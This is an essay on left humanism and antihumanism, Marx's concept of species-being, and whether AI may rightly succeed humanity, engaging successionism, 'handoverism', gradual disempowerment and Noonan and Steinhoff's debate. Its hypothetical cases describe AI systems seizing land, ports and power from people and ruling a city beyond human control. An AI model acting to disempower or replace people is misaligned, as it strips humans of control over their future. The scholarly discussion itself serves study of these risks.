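# Humanism and antihumanism on the left, and whether machines may succeed humanity

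## The question and the terms it needs

Humanism and antihumanism are rival views, both held on the political left, about the role "the human" should play in a theory of freedom. The left has usually called its aim emancipation, meaning an end to arrangements in which some people live and work under the power of others, such as slaveholders, employers or husbands. Left-wing humanists condemn these arrangements for what they do to human beings. Their antihumanist critics, many of them also socialists or feminists, reply that "the human being" is a poor foundation for the argument because the idea has a history, and for much of that history it left some people out.

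For most of the twentieth century, humanists and antihumanists on the left argued about how to read Marx and how to explain history. Their debate now also bears on artificial intelligence. Suppose machines could do everything better than people do, and could take humanity's place in running the world or even in living in it. Would a politics of emancipation have reason to object? Humanists may find it harder to say yes than it seems, and antihumanists may still be able to say yes, even though they seem to have given up the means of doing so.

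The supposition is much less remote than it was a year ago. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public AI models are quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the evaluator METR's assessment of the AI company Anthropic, which found that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the speedup. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

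### Five positions

Humanism in the broad sense is the view that human beings and their capacities matter most in ethics and politics. The version at issue here is Marxist humanism. Karl Marx thought that capitalism, in which the owners of workplaces hire others for wages and sell the product at a profit, alienates workers, and that this is worse than underpaying them. Take a seamstress who sews shirts she will never own, at a speed someone else sets, next to women she competes with for the job. In Marx's account, set out in notebooks he wrote in 1844 and first published in full in 1932, she is cut off from her product, from her own activity, from other people, and from her "species-being", the human capacity to produce freely, consciously and socially. Marxist humanists interpret the rest of Marx's work through this idea. They hold that the aim of socialism is the free development of the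 human powers that capitalism alienates, and that public ownership of factories is only a means to it.

Theoretical antihumanism is the thesis that nobody can explain society and history by starting from a human essence or a human subject. Its name has misled people ever since the French communist philosopher Louis Althusser defended it in the 1960s. Suppose the seamstress's factory cuts wages by a tenth. One could start with the owner's greed, or with what the work has done to the workers' humanity. An antihumanist starts with the rival firm that has cut its costs, which will bankrupt any owner who doesn't do the same. Even a saintly owner would have to cut wages. On this view, people occupy places in a set of relations that none of them designed, and those places explain most of what they do. This is a thesis about explanation, and it has no implications for whether the seamstress's hunger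 matters. Althusser wanted workers to win, and thought they needed a correct account of what they were up against.

Compare a book whose author really does wish humanity gone. In *The Ahuman Manifesto* the philosopher Patricia MacCormack urges people to stop having children, so that the species dies out and other life recovers. Alexander, in the review *The Ahuman Manifesto by Patricia MacCormack*, is hostile to the book, but reports that its preface promises joy and "radical compassion". That is a proposal about what ought to happen, and no account of the wage cut contains one. MacCormack's admirers could believe that greed explains the factory, and an Althusserian could hope that people flourish for another million years. (It is still fair to ask whether somebody who has given up the human essence as an explanation can bring it back as a reason for objecting to machines.)

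Critical posthumanism is theory that removes the human from the centre of thought and stresses people's ties with animals, machines and environments. Critical posthumanists use the name to mean a discourse that comes after human*ism*. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter distinguishes this sense from talk about "the posthuman", a figure that comes after human beings. Critical posthumanists oppose the belief that humans differ in kind from other animals and from technical objects, but Herbrechter says outright that the aim is not to overcome or negate the human as such. He gives people a special responsibility not to "argue themselves out of the picture", since they are the ones who must now take decisions on behalf of as many of the planet's inhabitants as possible, human and nonhuman. He classes the popular story in which AI supplants people as transhumanism.

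Transhumanists themselves hold that people should use technology to exceed present human limits. The official definition, which Steinhoff and Kjøsen quote in *Marxist Transhumanism or Transhumanist Marxism?* (2021), is about ending ageing and enhancing human capacities for people's benefit. Most recent transhumanism has been strongly pro-capitalist. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, expects machine intelligence to transform even death, but still expects a need for "business models". Steinhoff and Kjøsen trace the movement's ancestry to socialists of the early twentieth century, among them the Bolshevik philosopher Alexander Bogdanov and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, and conclude that the present hostility between Marxists and transhumanists is an accident of history. However, a shared ancestry cannot show whether Marxist and transhumanist goals are compatible.

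Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. The journalist Sigal Samuel, writing for Vox, defines successionists as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir". They think it wrong to restrain AI, or even to align it with human values (build it to pursue what people care about), and they would hand over the world to it even if humanity went extinct. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such ideas spread, lists three ways of presenting the replacement of humanity: as desirable, as heroic or as inevitable. The third does not imply approval, since something can be inevitable and dreadful. Dean Ball, an executive at the AI company OpenAI, spoke at Harvard in October 2026 about a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will displace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball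 Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this view because they find the outcome inevitable, not because they find it good. Someone who shares the forecast is a successionist only if they also approve of the outcome. Ball detests the idea, and he also thinks its adherents expect change too soon. Five or ten years ago, he said, they would have predicted far more joblessness from today's AI than there is. He later published the lecture, as his personal view, under the title *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

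### Torres's two distinctions

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a persistent critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, thinks the word "successionism" is as misleading as it is informative. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres draws two distinctions.

One concerns who comes after us. Some hope that people will enhance their bodies, merge with machines or upload their minds to computers until they are no longer members of our species. Others want newly built AI that does not descend from humans and would displace them, which Torres compares to an invasive species on an island. A person can denounce this displacement and still look forward to a world without biological humans. Torres puts Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in the first group, because Altman has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines.

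The other distinction is between coexistence and replacement. Torres divides the programme into two steps, first creating or becoming a posthuman species and then letting that species replace humanity. People who accept only the first step hold what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres thinks this view is hopeless because ordinary humans would be useless to the superior posthumans and would go on consuming land and energy, so they would "obviously" die out.

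The distinction is sound and useful as a definition, but the prediction is weaker because it assumes that posthumans would keep nothing they had no use for. Humans have saved some species at considerable expense and wiped out many more without much noticing, which is a reason to worry but doesn't make the outcome obvious. Torres also relies on the prediction to classify people. Torres lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as an example of a "pro-extinctionist", while granting that he would probably never say in public that the species *should* die out. If Amodei is wrong about coexistence, he has made a bad forecast, but that doesn't mean he wants extinction.

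The two distinctions also leave out who decides, which is a large omission for a politics of emancipation. Torres (2026) takes this up a week later in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, distinguishing between replacing people and disempowering them, and insists that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want an AI takeover of either kind. The figure is more rhetoric than measurement, but the complaint about consent does not depend on it.

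### Four test cases

The positions are easier to compare when applied to the same four examples, which differ in who succeeds humanity, whether people remain, and who made the choice.

| Case | Who comes after | Do people remain? | Who chose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformation | Changed descendants | Not in the end | Each generation, step by step |
| Imposed replacement | Newly built AI | No | A few owners and engineers |
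| Chosen handover | Newly built AI | No | Everyone, freely |
| Rule by machines | AI, alongside people | Yes | Possibly nobody |

In a case of *transformation*, a woman takes a gene therapy that doubles her memory, her children add implants, and each later generation makes a further change. After four centuries, her descendants run on hardware and feel nothing she would have recognised as hunger, though they still keep her letters.

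Nobody in this story kills or conquers anyone. If something has gone wrong, it is because "human" refers to something that her descendants ought to have kept, and anyone who thinks so has to explain what that is.

In this example of *imposed replacement*, three companies build AI systems that design their own successors. Within a decade, those systems have bought up the farmland, ports and power stations. Nobody outside the companies had a vote, and the last town empties when a data centre uses up its river for cooling.

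Nearly every political position condemns this, so the reasons matter more than the verdict. The wrong might lie in the deaths, the lack of a vote, the concentration of property, or the disappearance of humanity as such. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views on the ethics of extinction into three families. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad. On a further-loss view, the absence of humanity is an additional loss, however it came about. Pro-extinctionists hold that the absence would be an improvement. People who hold equivalence or further-loss views can all condemn the three companies, so their condemnation doesn't show which of the two views they hold.

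*Chosen handover.* In a world without classes, where nobody works for another's profit and everyone has time to study and argue, people debate for thirty years whether the machines they have built are wiser and kinder than themselves. They decide that the machines are, stop having children, and leave them the Earth.

No such humanity exists, and the story is deliberately far-fetched to exclude oppression. If nobody suffers or is forced, there is nothing to object to on an equivalence view, but there may still be a great deal to object to on a further-loss view. A Marxist whose only objection to AI is that capitalists own it would have to find another objection or concede.

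As an example of *rule by machines*, suppose an AI system sets Leeds's budget, laws and school curriculum. Everyone in the city has a good flat, a good doctor and money to spend. The residents still hold elections, but no council has overruled the system in forty years and nobody remembers how to.

Of the four cases, this one is closest to current debate, and its vocabulary can mislead. When people in the AI industry talk about "handover" or "handoverism", they usually mean something like Leeds, not the chosen handover above. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found that many people in San Francisco regard it as one of the better outcomes, in which humanity survives as the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation it no longer steers. Teslo asks where most people's consent comes in. The companies now publicly distance themselves from handover. OpenAI's *People must remain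 in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and Amodei has rejected a report by the news site Axios that described a wish to surrender human control as central to Anthropic's outlook. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts the denial as consistent with Amodei's record but doubts that any company has an alternative. He knows of only one plan that avoids handover without being at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence.

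Leeds could also arrive there without a coup or anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states, markets and cultures have served people tolerably well because they could not run without people's work and cooperation. Once machines do the work more cheaply, that reason disappears, and any firm or government that insists on human involvement loses ground to those that do not.

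The residents' loss is harder to name than the losses in the other cases, since they are healthy and mostly content. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to *set* attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. It adds that control comes in levels, so a person may keep it at one level and lose it at another. The paper also reports three forms of disempowerment from earlier work by Bales: domination, where AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, where people lose the power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, where AI systems play the key part in deciding humanity's future. Leeds is a plain case of disenfranchisement with very little incapacitation. Its residents plan their own evenings and careers and generally get what they set out to get, but they no longer decide together what the city is for.

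## Species-being: what Marx thought emancipation would free

A Marxist could hold that the comfortable residents of Leeds are not free. The argument for this comes from the notebooks Marx filled in Paris in 1844, at twenty-six, after Prussian censors had closed the newspaper he edited. He never prepared them for print, and they are fragmentary and obscure in places. Readers still disagree about their central term, species-being. The disagreement matters for machines because on one reading a machine could have species-being, while on another it could not have the kind Marx wanted to free.

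### The argument of 1844

The economists Marx was reading took private property as given and explained most other things by greed and competition. In *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx complains that they assume what they ought to explain. He begins with what he calls an economic fact, that workers become poorer the more wealth they produce. This was a poor forecast of pay, since European factory workers earned considerably more in 1900 than in 1844. But most of the argument is about power over work, and it starts from a claim about what work is to a human being.

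Marx writes that an animal is "immediately one with its life activity". A spider, for example, spins without considering whether to do something else. People can step back from what they are doing and ask whether to do it, how, and for whom. Marx calls this conscious life activity and thinks it is the reason human activity can be free.

He admits that bees, beavers and ants also produce things, but he thinks they make only what they or their young immediately need. People produce even when they are free from need, and in his view only then do they truly produce. They can also work to standards that are not their own. A carpenter who builds a stable sizes it for a horse, and may care whether it looks good. Marx may be wrong about animals, but his case against the factory requires only that people can work in this way. It would still hold if some animals could too.

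Marx took the word "species" from the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach. *Toward Species Being*, an essay in the journal Logos, recounts Feuerbach's argument that only human beings are conscious of themselves as members of a kind, and that they had projected their own qualities onto their gods, so that the Greeks worshipped gods with Greek qualities. Marx wrote that "The more man puts into God, the less he retains in himself", and he thought the same happens to workers and their products. Feuerbach had treated species-being as mainly a matter of thought, but Marx identified it with labour, which people do together, with tools and words that other people made.

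Now take the seamstress again. She sews collars in a Leicester factory, sixty an hour, for shirts that sell at £40.

She is alienated first from her *product*. Marx's complaint is that the product comes back as a power over her, not simply that she doesn't keep the shirts, since a baker doesn't keep the bread either. Her work on the shirts helps to make the profit that the owner spends on a new machine. The machine then sets her pace by feeding her ninety collars an hour, and she has to keep up or leave.

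Her *activity* isn't hers either. Someone else chooses the collar, the speed and the breaks. She sews only for what the wage will buy, and Marx says that people shun such work "like the plague" as soon as nothing compels them to do it. She feels at home only when she isn't working, so she looks for freedom in eating, drinking and dressing up. Marx grants that these are human pleasures, but thinks something has gone wrong when they are all that is left.

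Alienation from *species-being* is harder to picture, because she still has the abilities it concerns. She can imagine a coat that doesn't exist yet, argue with a friend about how to cut it, and draw on what tailors have worked out over centuries. Even sewing a collar takes some of these abilities, but in the factory she uses them only to stay alive. Her industry is a human achievement that can clothe whole cities, yet she has no part in deciding what it is for.

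She is also alienated from *other people*, including the women she competes with, the owner who gains from her tiredness, and the customer she knows only as an order number. Marx treats this as a consequence of the other forms of alienation. People who meet as workers and owners judge one another by those positions.

Unlike most reformers, Marx didn't think higher wages would free workers. A forced rise in wages would be "nothing but better payment for the slave", and equal wages for everyone would only turn society into "an abstract capitalist". He says the workers' emancipation contains everyone's, because all servitude is some variation on the worker's relation to production. This is one of his weaker steps, since husbands ruled wives long before there were factories, and Marx doesn't show how that rule derives from production, unless one stretches "production" to cover the household.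 He also argues that alienated labour first gave rise to private property, and that each later influenced the other. He then asks how people came to alienate their labour in the first place, remarks that this way of putting the question already contains the solution, and breaks off soon afterwards.

If the product belongs to an alien power, Marx asks, who is that power? He rejects the gods and then nature, and concludes that it can be "only man himself". He had no reason to consider machines. Faced with Leeds, a follower of Marx must either identify the people behind the machine who benefit from it or give up the claim that only human beings can dominate human beings.

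Marx calls the cure communism. In a later part of the notebooks, which *Toward Species Being* quotes, he describes it as "the riddle of history solved" and the "complete return of man to himself". In this return, people would recover powers that they built up together but have never controlled, such as science and large-scale industry. Marx did not have a golden age in mind, since he had already dismissed appeals to a "fictitious primordial condition".

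### Bodies, society and free time

Elsewhere in the same notebooks, Marx says that people are active but that each is also "a suffering, conditioned and limited creature, like animals and plants". By suffering he means depending on things outside oneself, as a hungry person depends on food. *Transhumanism and Marxism* (Steinhoff, 2014) treats activity and neediness as belonging together in human nature. Following the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, Steinhoff counts company, education and culture among the needs, so someone with plenty of food but no human contact still lacks something a human being requires. Need also drives activity. Marx says people are passionate because they feel what they lack, and that passion is the force with which they pursue it. A being with no needs would have little reason to work for anything, so neediness is not only an obstacle to the free production Marx admired.

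A year later, in 1845, Marx seemed to contradict this in the sixth of his eleven short theses on Feuerbach, where he wrote that the human essence is "no abstraction inhering in each single individual" but "the ensemble of social relations". If the seamstress's essence is literally her social relations, and those are the relations of a Leicester factory, then she has no further essence from which the factory could alienate her. Althusser took 1845 as the point at which Marx broke with his early humanism. An essay in Monthly Review rejects that account and argues that Marx developed the early view into a fuller materialism.

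The best-known defence of a Marxist concept of human nature is *Marx and Human Nature* (1983), a short book by the political theorist Norman Geras, much of it about this one thesis. Geras first separates two meanings of "nature": the needs and abilities that people share in every period, and the overall character of people at a particular time and place, which varies. He then considers what the thesis could mean. Marx may have meant that social relations *condition* what people are like, or that the human essence *shows itself* in those relations. Both readings are compatible with a shared human nature. The thesis would deny a shared nature only if it meant that social relations determine people completely, leaving no traits common to all.

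Geras argues that this last interpretation conflicts with too much of what Marx wrote, including what he wrote afterwards. *The German Ideology*, which Marx and Engels began within months of the theses, starts from the premise that people must eat, drink, and find shelter and clothing before they can make history. In *Capital*, two decades later, Marx criticizes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham for judging what is useful without studying the people who would use it. Marx argues that just as one has to study dogs to find out what is useful to a dog, one has to consider human nature in general, and then the form it takes in each epoch, to judge human affairs. Geras adds that Marx's theory of history depends on people sharing certain needs and abilities, since without them it could not explain why people produce at all.

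This is persuasive, but it shows only that Marx kept *a* concept of human nature, not that he kept the one from 1844. A critic could condemn starvation wages by appealing to a permanent need for food and rest, without mentioning free, conscious production. Permanent needs can also change in some respects. Steinhoff (2021), in *The Oppression of Nature and the Latent Transhumanism of Marxism*, quotes Marx's drafts of the 1850s, where he writes that hunger is hunger, but the "hunger gratified by cooked meat eaten with a knife and fork" differs from the hunger of someone tearing at raw meat with hands and teeth.

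The third volume of *Capital*, which Engels put together from Marx's drafts and published in 1894, also changes the place of work in Marx's account. People will always have to do some work in order to live, and Marx calls this the realm of necessity. Freedom within it is limited to the producers governing their exchange with nature together and "in a rational way", with as little effort as possible, instead of being ruled by it as "a blind power". The "true realm of freedom" lies beyond that, in "the development of human powers as an end in itself", and it depends on a shorter working day. Under communism, the seamstress might still sew collars for two hours in the morning, on terms she had helped to set. Marx seems to expect more of people's free time here than he did in 1844, when he expected them to find themselves in their work. But the 1844 notebooks already say that people truly produce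 only when they are free from need, which narrows the difference.

Leeds meets only part of the standard in this passage. Machines have taken over nearly all the necessary work, which leaves the residents plenty of time to develop their powers. But Marx also asks for collective control by the producers, and the residents have none. An admirer of the system could reply that it isn't the *blind* power Marx objected to, but that still wouldn't give the residents control. Marx never considered such a case, so this conclusion is an inference from his premises, though a fairly safe one.

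### Three readings and a shipyard

Suppose that a few hundred conscious AI systems, owned by nobody, occupy a disused shipyard in Gdańsk. They argue over designs, learn from one another, build ships that nobody ordered, scrap some for being ugly, and debate what sort of machine they should become. Do they have species-being? If they flourish, is that the emancipation Marx meant?

The answers depend on whether species-being is membership of a biological kind, a set of capacities, or a historical process. Marx wrote nothing about such machines, so the verdicts below are this report's inferences, except for one by the media theorist Nick Dyer-Witheford.

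On the *kind reading*, to have species-being is to be a member of the human species, with its particular body and needs. Dibley's *Nature is Us* contrasts the human as a biological species with the human as a being able to direct its species' life, and the kind reading ties the second idea to the first. Marx supports this reading when he says that estranged labour takes people's own bodies from them. Crinson's *The Dialectics of the Biosocial* (2021) likewise understands species-being as bodily properties combined with the labour through which people act on nature. *Toward Species Being* is more explicit, saying that species-being will become real when society includes all of *Homo sapiens* and the species consciously plans its own life. On this reading, the machines in the shipyard lack human species-being because they don't belong to the species, so their success cannot be humanity's emancipation.

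Machines might also have a species-being of their own. In *Toward a Theory of Nonhuman Species-Being*, Fair and McMullen (2023) propose that animals do. They argue that capitalism puts animals to work and alienates them, sometimes from their own flesh, as with chickens bred for meat. One of their cases is a captive elephant in Kerala that picked up its own chains, without any command, and beat a wild elephant with them. Fair and McMullen want to ground animals' species-being in how animals differ from people, so that a hen would flourish as a hen. Some earlier writers considered the idea unthinkable, because Marx defined species-being by contrast with animals. If the idea works, it can extend to machines. A reader could then care about the shipyard for its own sake and still deny that its flourishing frees any human being, any more than a hen's does.

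Anyone who reads species-being as membership in the human kind still has to explain why membership matters so much. The most obvious reason is that humans have needs, but the machines in the example need electricity and spare parts, and they could feel the lack of them. If the machines do feel it, only membership separates them from people, and Marx never explains why membership alone should matter so much.

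The *capacity reading* avoids this problem. Marx writes that "free, conscious activity is man's species-character", which describes an activity without mentioning a body. On this reading, anything that engages in this activity has species-being. That includes the machines in the shipyard, which choose their work, produce beyond their needs, care about beauty and do it all together.

The most likely objection is that they only appear to do it together. *Toward Species Being* takes the idea of "socialness", the ability to belong to a culture, from the sociologist Harry Collins. In his illustration, a member of the Azande people of central Africa can divine a witch but not take out a mortgage, while the reverse is true of a British person. Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch argued in 1998 that human action gets its meaning from the society around it, and the essay uses this argument to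 distinguish people from computers, which on this view only repeat set patterns. That was a reasonable description of computers in 1998, but it gives no reason to think that machines could never share a culture, and the machines in Gdańsk already have one.

The essay also reports Collins's view that some human beings lack socialness, with feral children and severely autistic people as examples. The second example is questionable, but other cases raise the same problem. A newborn baety or a man with advanced dementia does much less free and conscious production than the shipyard does. If species-being is just the capacity for such production, then the machines have it and some people don't. Most Marxist humanists would presumably answer that the baby and the man belong to a species whose members typically have the capacity. That is a decent answer, but it makes species-being depend again on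 the kind of being someone is.

Unlike the kind reading, the capacity reading allows the machines' flourishing to count as an instance of what Marx valued. A successionist could go further and quote *Capital* on the development of powers "as an end in itself", leaving out the word "human". If the machines produce more freely than people ever did, and will continue to do so for a million years, then perhaps they should inherit the world on Marx's own principles.

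This skips a step, because emancipation is always the emancipation of somebody. The seamstress helped to build powers that she doesn't control. If machines exercise similar powers in Gdańsk after she and everyone like her has died, that restores nothing to her, just as a prisoner isn't freed because a stranger was never jailed. A capacity reader can accept that the machines have species-being, and even that freeing them from an owner would be emancipation in Marx's sense, without agreeing that they may replace people. The argument for replacement also needs the premise that it doesn't matter who has these powers so long as somebody does. Marx doesn't say that in the notebooks, and his complaint that labour estranges people from what is theirs counts against it.

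The *process reading* is Dyer-Witheford's. In *1844/2004/2044* (2004), he described the human as "a bootstrapped, self-reinforcing loop" of cooperation, technical skill and awareness that changes its own natural basis. In *Digital labour, species-becoming and the global worker* (2010), he developed the idea and suggested "species-becoming" as a better name, since the only essence of this species is its "historical plasticity". Alienation then concerns "who, or what, controls collective self-transformation", rather than a fall from some natural condition. It occurs when one class steers the development of everybody else. In a 2014 article, Steinhoff similarly calls the human "the animal whose nature is to change its own nature".

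This reading fits the sixth thesis better than the kind reading does, and it doesn't depend on a golden age. It still has a constant, since, as Fair and McMullen point out, the capacity for continual change is itself permanent and essential. Geras's constants are a bigger problem for it, because plasticity alone cannot explain what is wrong with hunger, or with a society that slowly adapts people until they like being ruled. Dyer-Witheford could respond to the case of the adapted society by asking who did the adapting, but explaining what is wrong with hunger seems to require something closer to Geras's list of needs.

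On the process reading, the verdict on the shipyard depends entirely on how the machines came to be there. Dyer-Witheford himself objects to the usual route. He thinks capitalism, as it tries to get past the limits of the human body and mind, is heading towards a "successor species", and he names the roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil among its ideologists. In his view, this "singularity capitalism" promises transformation to a few and gives everyone else no real say in its direction, while using up the lives of the coltan miners, chip assemblers and organ sellers who supply it. So he condemns imposed replacement, but his complaint is about who is in control, and he doesn't argue that the successors would be worse for not being human.

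Suppose instead that all of humanity had built the Gdańsk machines after long and free debate. Dyer-Witheford's objection would no longer apply, and the process reading could not appeal to a fixed human form, because it recognizes none. It would still matter what people did next. If they joined in the shipyard's arguments and changed along with the machines, the process he describes would continue with new members. If they left every decision to the machines, their part in it would end, even if the machines decided well.

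## Can a Marxist want a future without humans? Noonan, Mason and Steinhoff

If human beings are whatever they make of themselves, a Marxist has no obvious reason to want them to stop changing themselves while they still look human. In 2021 the journal New Proposals published two opposing views on this in the same issue. James Steinhoff argued that Marxism is already transhumanist, although most Marxists have forgotten it. The philosopher Jeffrey Noonan (2021), in *Marxist Transhumanism?*, argued that combining Marxism with transhumanism is incoherent.

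### Noonan's argument

Noonan grants his opponents that a superintelligent machine is possible, that people transform themselves, and that Marx set no limit on the forms society might take. He disputes only whether socialists should want such a machine, and he thinks they should not.

Noonan defines transhumanism narrowly. Many transhumanists want only longer lives and better memories, but he counts them as traditional humanists. For him, a real transhumanist wants to leave organic life behind and eventually reach what Kurzweil calls the Singularity, which Noonan describes as a mind that gets whatever it wants by thinking of it. Steinhoff objects that hardly any transhumanist except Kurzweil expects such perfection. Noonan replies that anyone who wants to transcend humanity *ought* to want it, which lets him exclude people who would be content with three hundred years of good health.

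His first premise is that socialism solves the problems of finite, needy beings. He borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who took it from David Hume, the idea that questions of justice arise only in certain circumstances, mainly when there is not quite enough of what people need. A town with one clinic, for example, has to decide whom the doctor sees first. In a class society, the owners' interest in getting richer largely settles such questions, while in a democratic society everybody takes part in deciding them. A mind that could create clinics at will would have no such decisions to make.

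From this Noonan concludes that superintelligence would end the conditions in which politics makes sense. He concedes that it would also end exploitation, alienation and oppression. But there would be no human society left, so the result would not be socialist, or liberal, or anything else that existing theories can describe.

That may be true of a god, but machines could replace people without being godlike. The ones in the Gdańsk shipyard need electricity and spare parts, and two of them may need the same crane. They would face scarcity, and some of them could exploit the others, so politics might carry on without us and might even be socialist. A goal also isn't incoherent just because reaching it would make a theory obsolete. Marx and Engels hoped to make class struggle itself obsolete. Showing that a world of godlike machines would be *bad*, and not just unsocialist, would take a separate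 argument.

Noonan thinks transhumanists value adventure and constant change above all, whereas the basic value of socialist humanism is concern for one another's well-being. People feel this concern because they depend on one another. If someone needs me, I have to put down what I was doing and help, so a connection to another person is always a claim on my time. If nobody had needs, nobody would have such a claim on anyone else. He therefore calls the wish to transcend human need "tantamount to euthanasia".

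If a widower in Hull has a bad hip, his neighbour might carry his shopping up three flights of stairs and stay for tea. With a new hip he wouldn't need her help, but she might still come for tea. Noonan supports vaccines, treatments and longer lives, so he must think that some needs can be removed without harming the social bond, but he doesn't say which ones can't. People also care about those who need little from them, as parents care about a grown daughter who earns more than they do. And need ties the Leicester seamstress to the factory owner at least as firmly as it ties the widower to his neighbour. Noonan would reasonably blame capitalism for the terms on which she and the owner meet, but then the terms matter as much as the need.

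A more modest version of the premise is harder to dismiss, namely that someone who needed nobody, and whom nobody needed, would be missing much of what makes a human life worth having. Suppose a machine carries the widower's shopping, reads his X-rays and talks to him about football in the evening. He still has all his needs, but he no longer needs a *person* to meet them, and if everyone in Hull has the same machine, nobody needs him either. Noonan quotes Marx's slogan for a fully developed socialism, "From each according to their abilities, to each according to their needs", and reads it as an ethical principle as well as an economic one. People want to contribute because somebody needs what they contribute. If machines met every need, they would satisfy the second half of the slogan, but people's contributions would no longer have a purpose. This worry looks more pressing than the one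 about gods, since it only requires machines that are very useful.

His next premise is that a superintelligence would have no reason to care about human goods. What is good for a being depends on its needs, powers and capacities, and a superintelligence's would be very different from ours. He thinks it would take about as much interest in our pleasures as God takes in a football catch. At worst, it would destroy people as a nuisance. He cites Moravec, who observed that societies with less technology rarely survive intact after meeting societies with more.

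The worry is reasonable, but the inference from what is good *for* a being to what it cares *about* is weak. A retired accountant may spend her weekends counting newts, although nothing that is good for a newt is good for her. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Noonan cites, has a better argument for the same worry: a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, so nobody can count on intelligence alone to make it kind. Indifference is then a serious danger but not a certainty, and much depends on how people build the machine. The colonial comparison points the other way, because settlers dispossessed people to get the same land, water and labour, not because their needs were alien. Machines that wanted our rivers for cooling would be dangerous for that reason, however well they understood us.

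### If superintelligence is not far off

The remaining premise is about time. Noonan wrote in 2021 that the superintelligence Kurzweil predicts would not arrive within years or decades, and probably not within centuries. He says political struggle is for the sake of tomorrow, not a better world 100,000 years from now. Anyone who put the distant superintelligence first would have to treat class struggle as "noise" that interrupts the research.

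This premise now looks the weakest, as METR's findings on the speedup at Anthropic suggest. Noonan was estimating when a mind could think objects into existence, which may still be centuries away, or impossible. But a machine could displace people without that ability, just by doing their work and making their decisions better and more cheaply than they do.

Much of his argument holds without the timetable. He says that the premises about politics and time are not enough, because Steinhoff could answer that socialism should come first and transcendence later, once a socialist society can pursue it properly. He replies that even very patient socialists could not expect the eventual machine to care about anything they had fought for. So the case against *wanting* such a machine depends on the premises about care and indifference.

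His practical advice has held up less well. In 2021 he could tell socialists that transhumanist ideals were not their most urgent task and that they should concentrate on what people need now. But if machines that can replace people may arrive while today's workers are still in their jobs, his own rule about tomorrow makes AI a central issue for socialists.

A short timetable is at least as big a problem for the other side. "Socialism first, transcendence later" only works if there is enough time. If the machines arrive under present ownership, no classless humanity will exist to decide what to do with them. Steinhoff almost certainly knows of this danger, since he co-wrote a 2019 book that warns of a capitalism without human beings, but knowing about it doesn't ensure that socialism comes first.

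### Three views of technology in Marx

Marx was enthusiastic about machines, which is an obvious difficulty for Noonan. He answers by finding three different attitudes in Marx's writings.

In the 1844 notebooks, Marx treats science and technology as responses to need. People have to work or die, so they study how nature behaves and build tools. However powerful the tools become, people still depend on nature and on each other. This dependence brings suffering, which Noonan calls an occasion for forming meaningful relationships. He quotes Marx's line that if you love without evoking love in return, your love is "impotent – a misfortune". Socialism can stop money from buying affection, but it can't make anyone love you. A mind that got whatever it wished for could never suffer this misfortune, but it also could never be loved by someone who was free to refuse.

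Marx's economic writings from the 1850s onward are more favourable to transhumanists. He argues that a system of ownership first helps technology to develop and later holds it back, until a revolution removes the obstruction. The revolution is meant to free people's time rather than pile up goods, and Marx looks forward to a day when nobody does work that a thing could do. Noonan admits that this is the best evidence for a transhumanist Marx, and that Marx would plausibly have welcomed AI. But he replies that Marx still defined wealth under socialism as the "totality of human needs", so a richer society would have more needs. Steinhoff supports the opposite view with a passage from the same manuscripts, where wealth means developing humanity's creative powers, with no yardstick fixed in advance. The two quotations are fair, since Marx wanted people to have both rich needs and unlimited development.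 He seems not to have asked what would happen if the development did away with the needs.

The last attitude is fear. Marx distinguished between capital that takes over a craft and hires the people who practise it, and capital that rebuilds the work around its own requirements, which he called "real subsumption". The Leicester seamstress went from the first kind to the second when the new machine began to feed her ninety collars an hour. Noonan imagines this process completed, with capital programming every moment of a worker's life. He says he is inferring this nightmare from scattered remarks. He takes it as a warning about technology without human purposes behind it, not only about technology that capitalists own.

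Noonan derives a limit from this warning. Socialists may develop any technology that preserves the organic needs on which the social bond depends and leaves people room to act for themselves. People may live much longer, but they should still die eventually. He expects people in a good society to decide at some point that they have lived long enough, and to make room for others. He defends the limit by appealing to an obligation that people have to each other and to "an aesthetic preference for organic life over the machinic". Readers who don't share that preference have only the obligation as a reason to accept the limit.

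### Steinhoff and the oppression of nature

Steinhoff starts from Marxists' routine criticism of reification, which means treating something people made, and could change, as a fixed fact. Adam Smith, for example, thought that people divide up their labour because they have a natural propensity to barter. Marxists answer that people acquired the propensity in a particular kind of society. Steinhoff asks why Marxists don't extend this criticism to the human body. If capital and religion are barriers to what people could make of themselves, then so are physical limits such as a worn-out hip.

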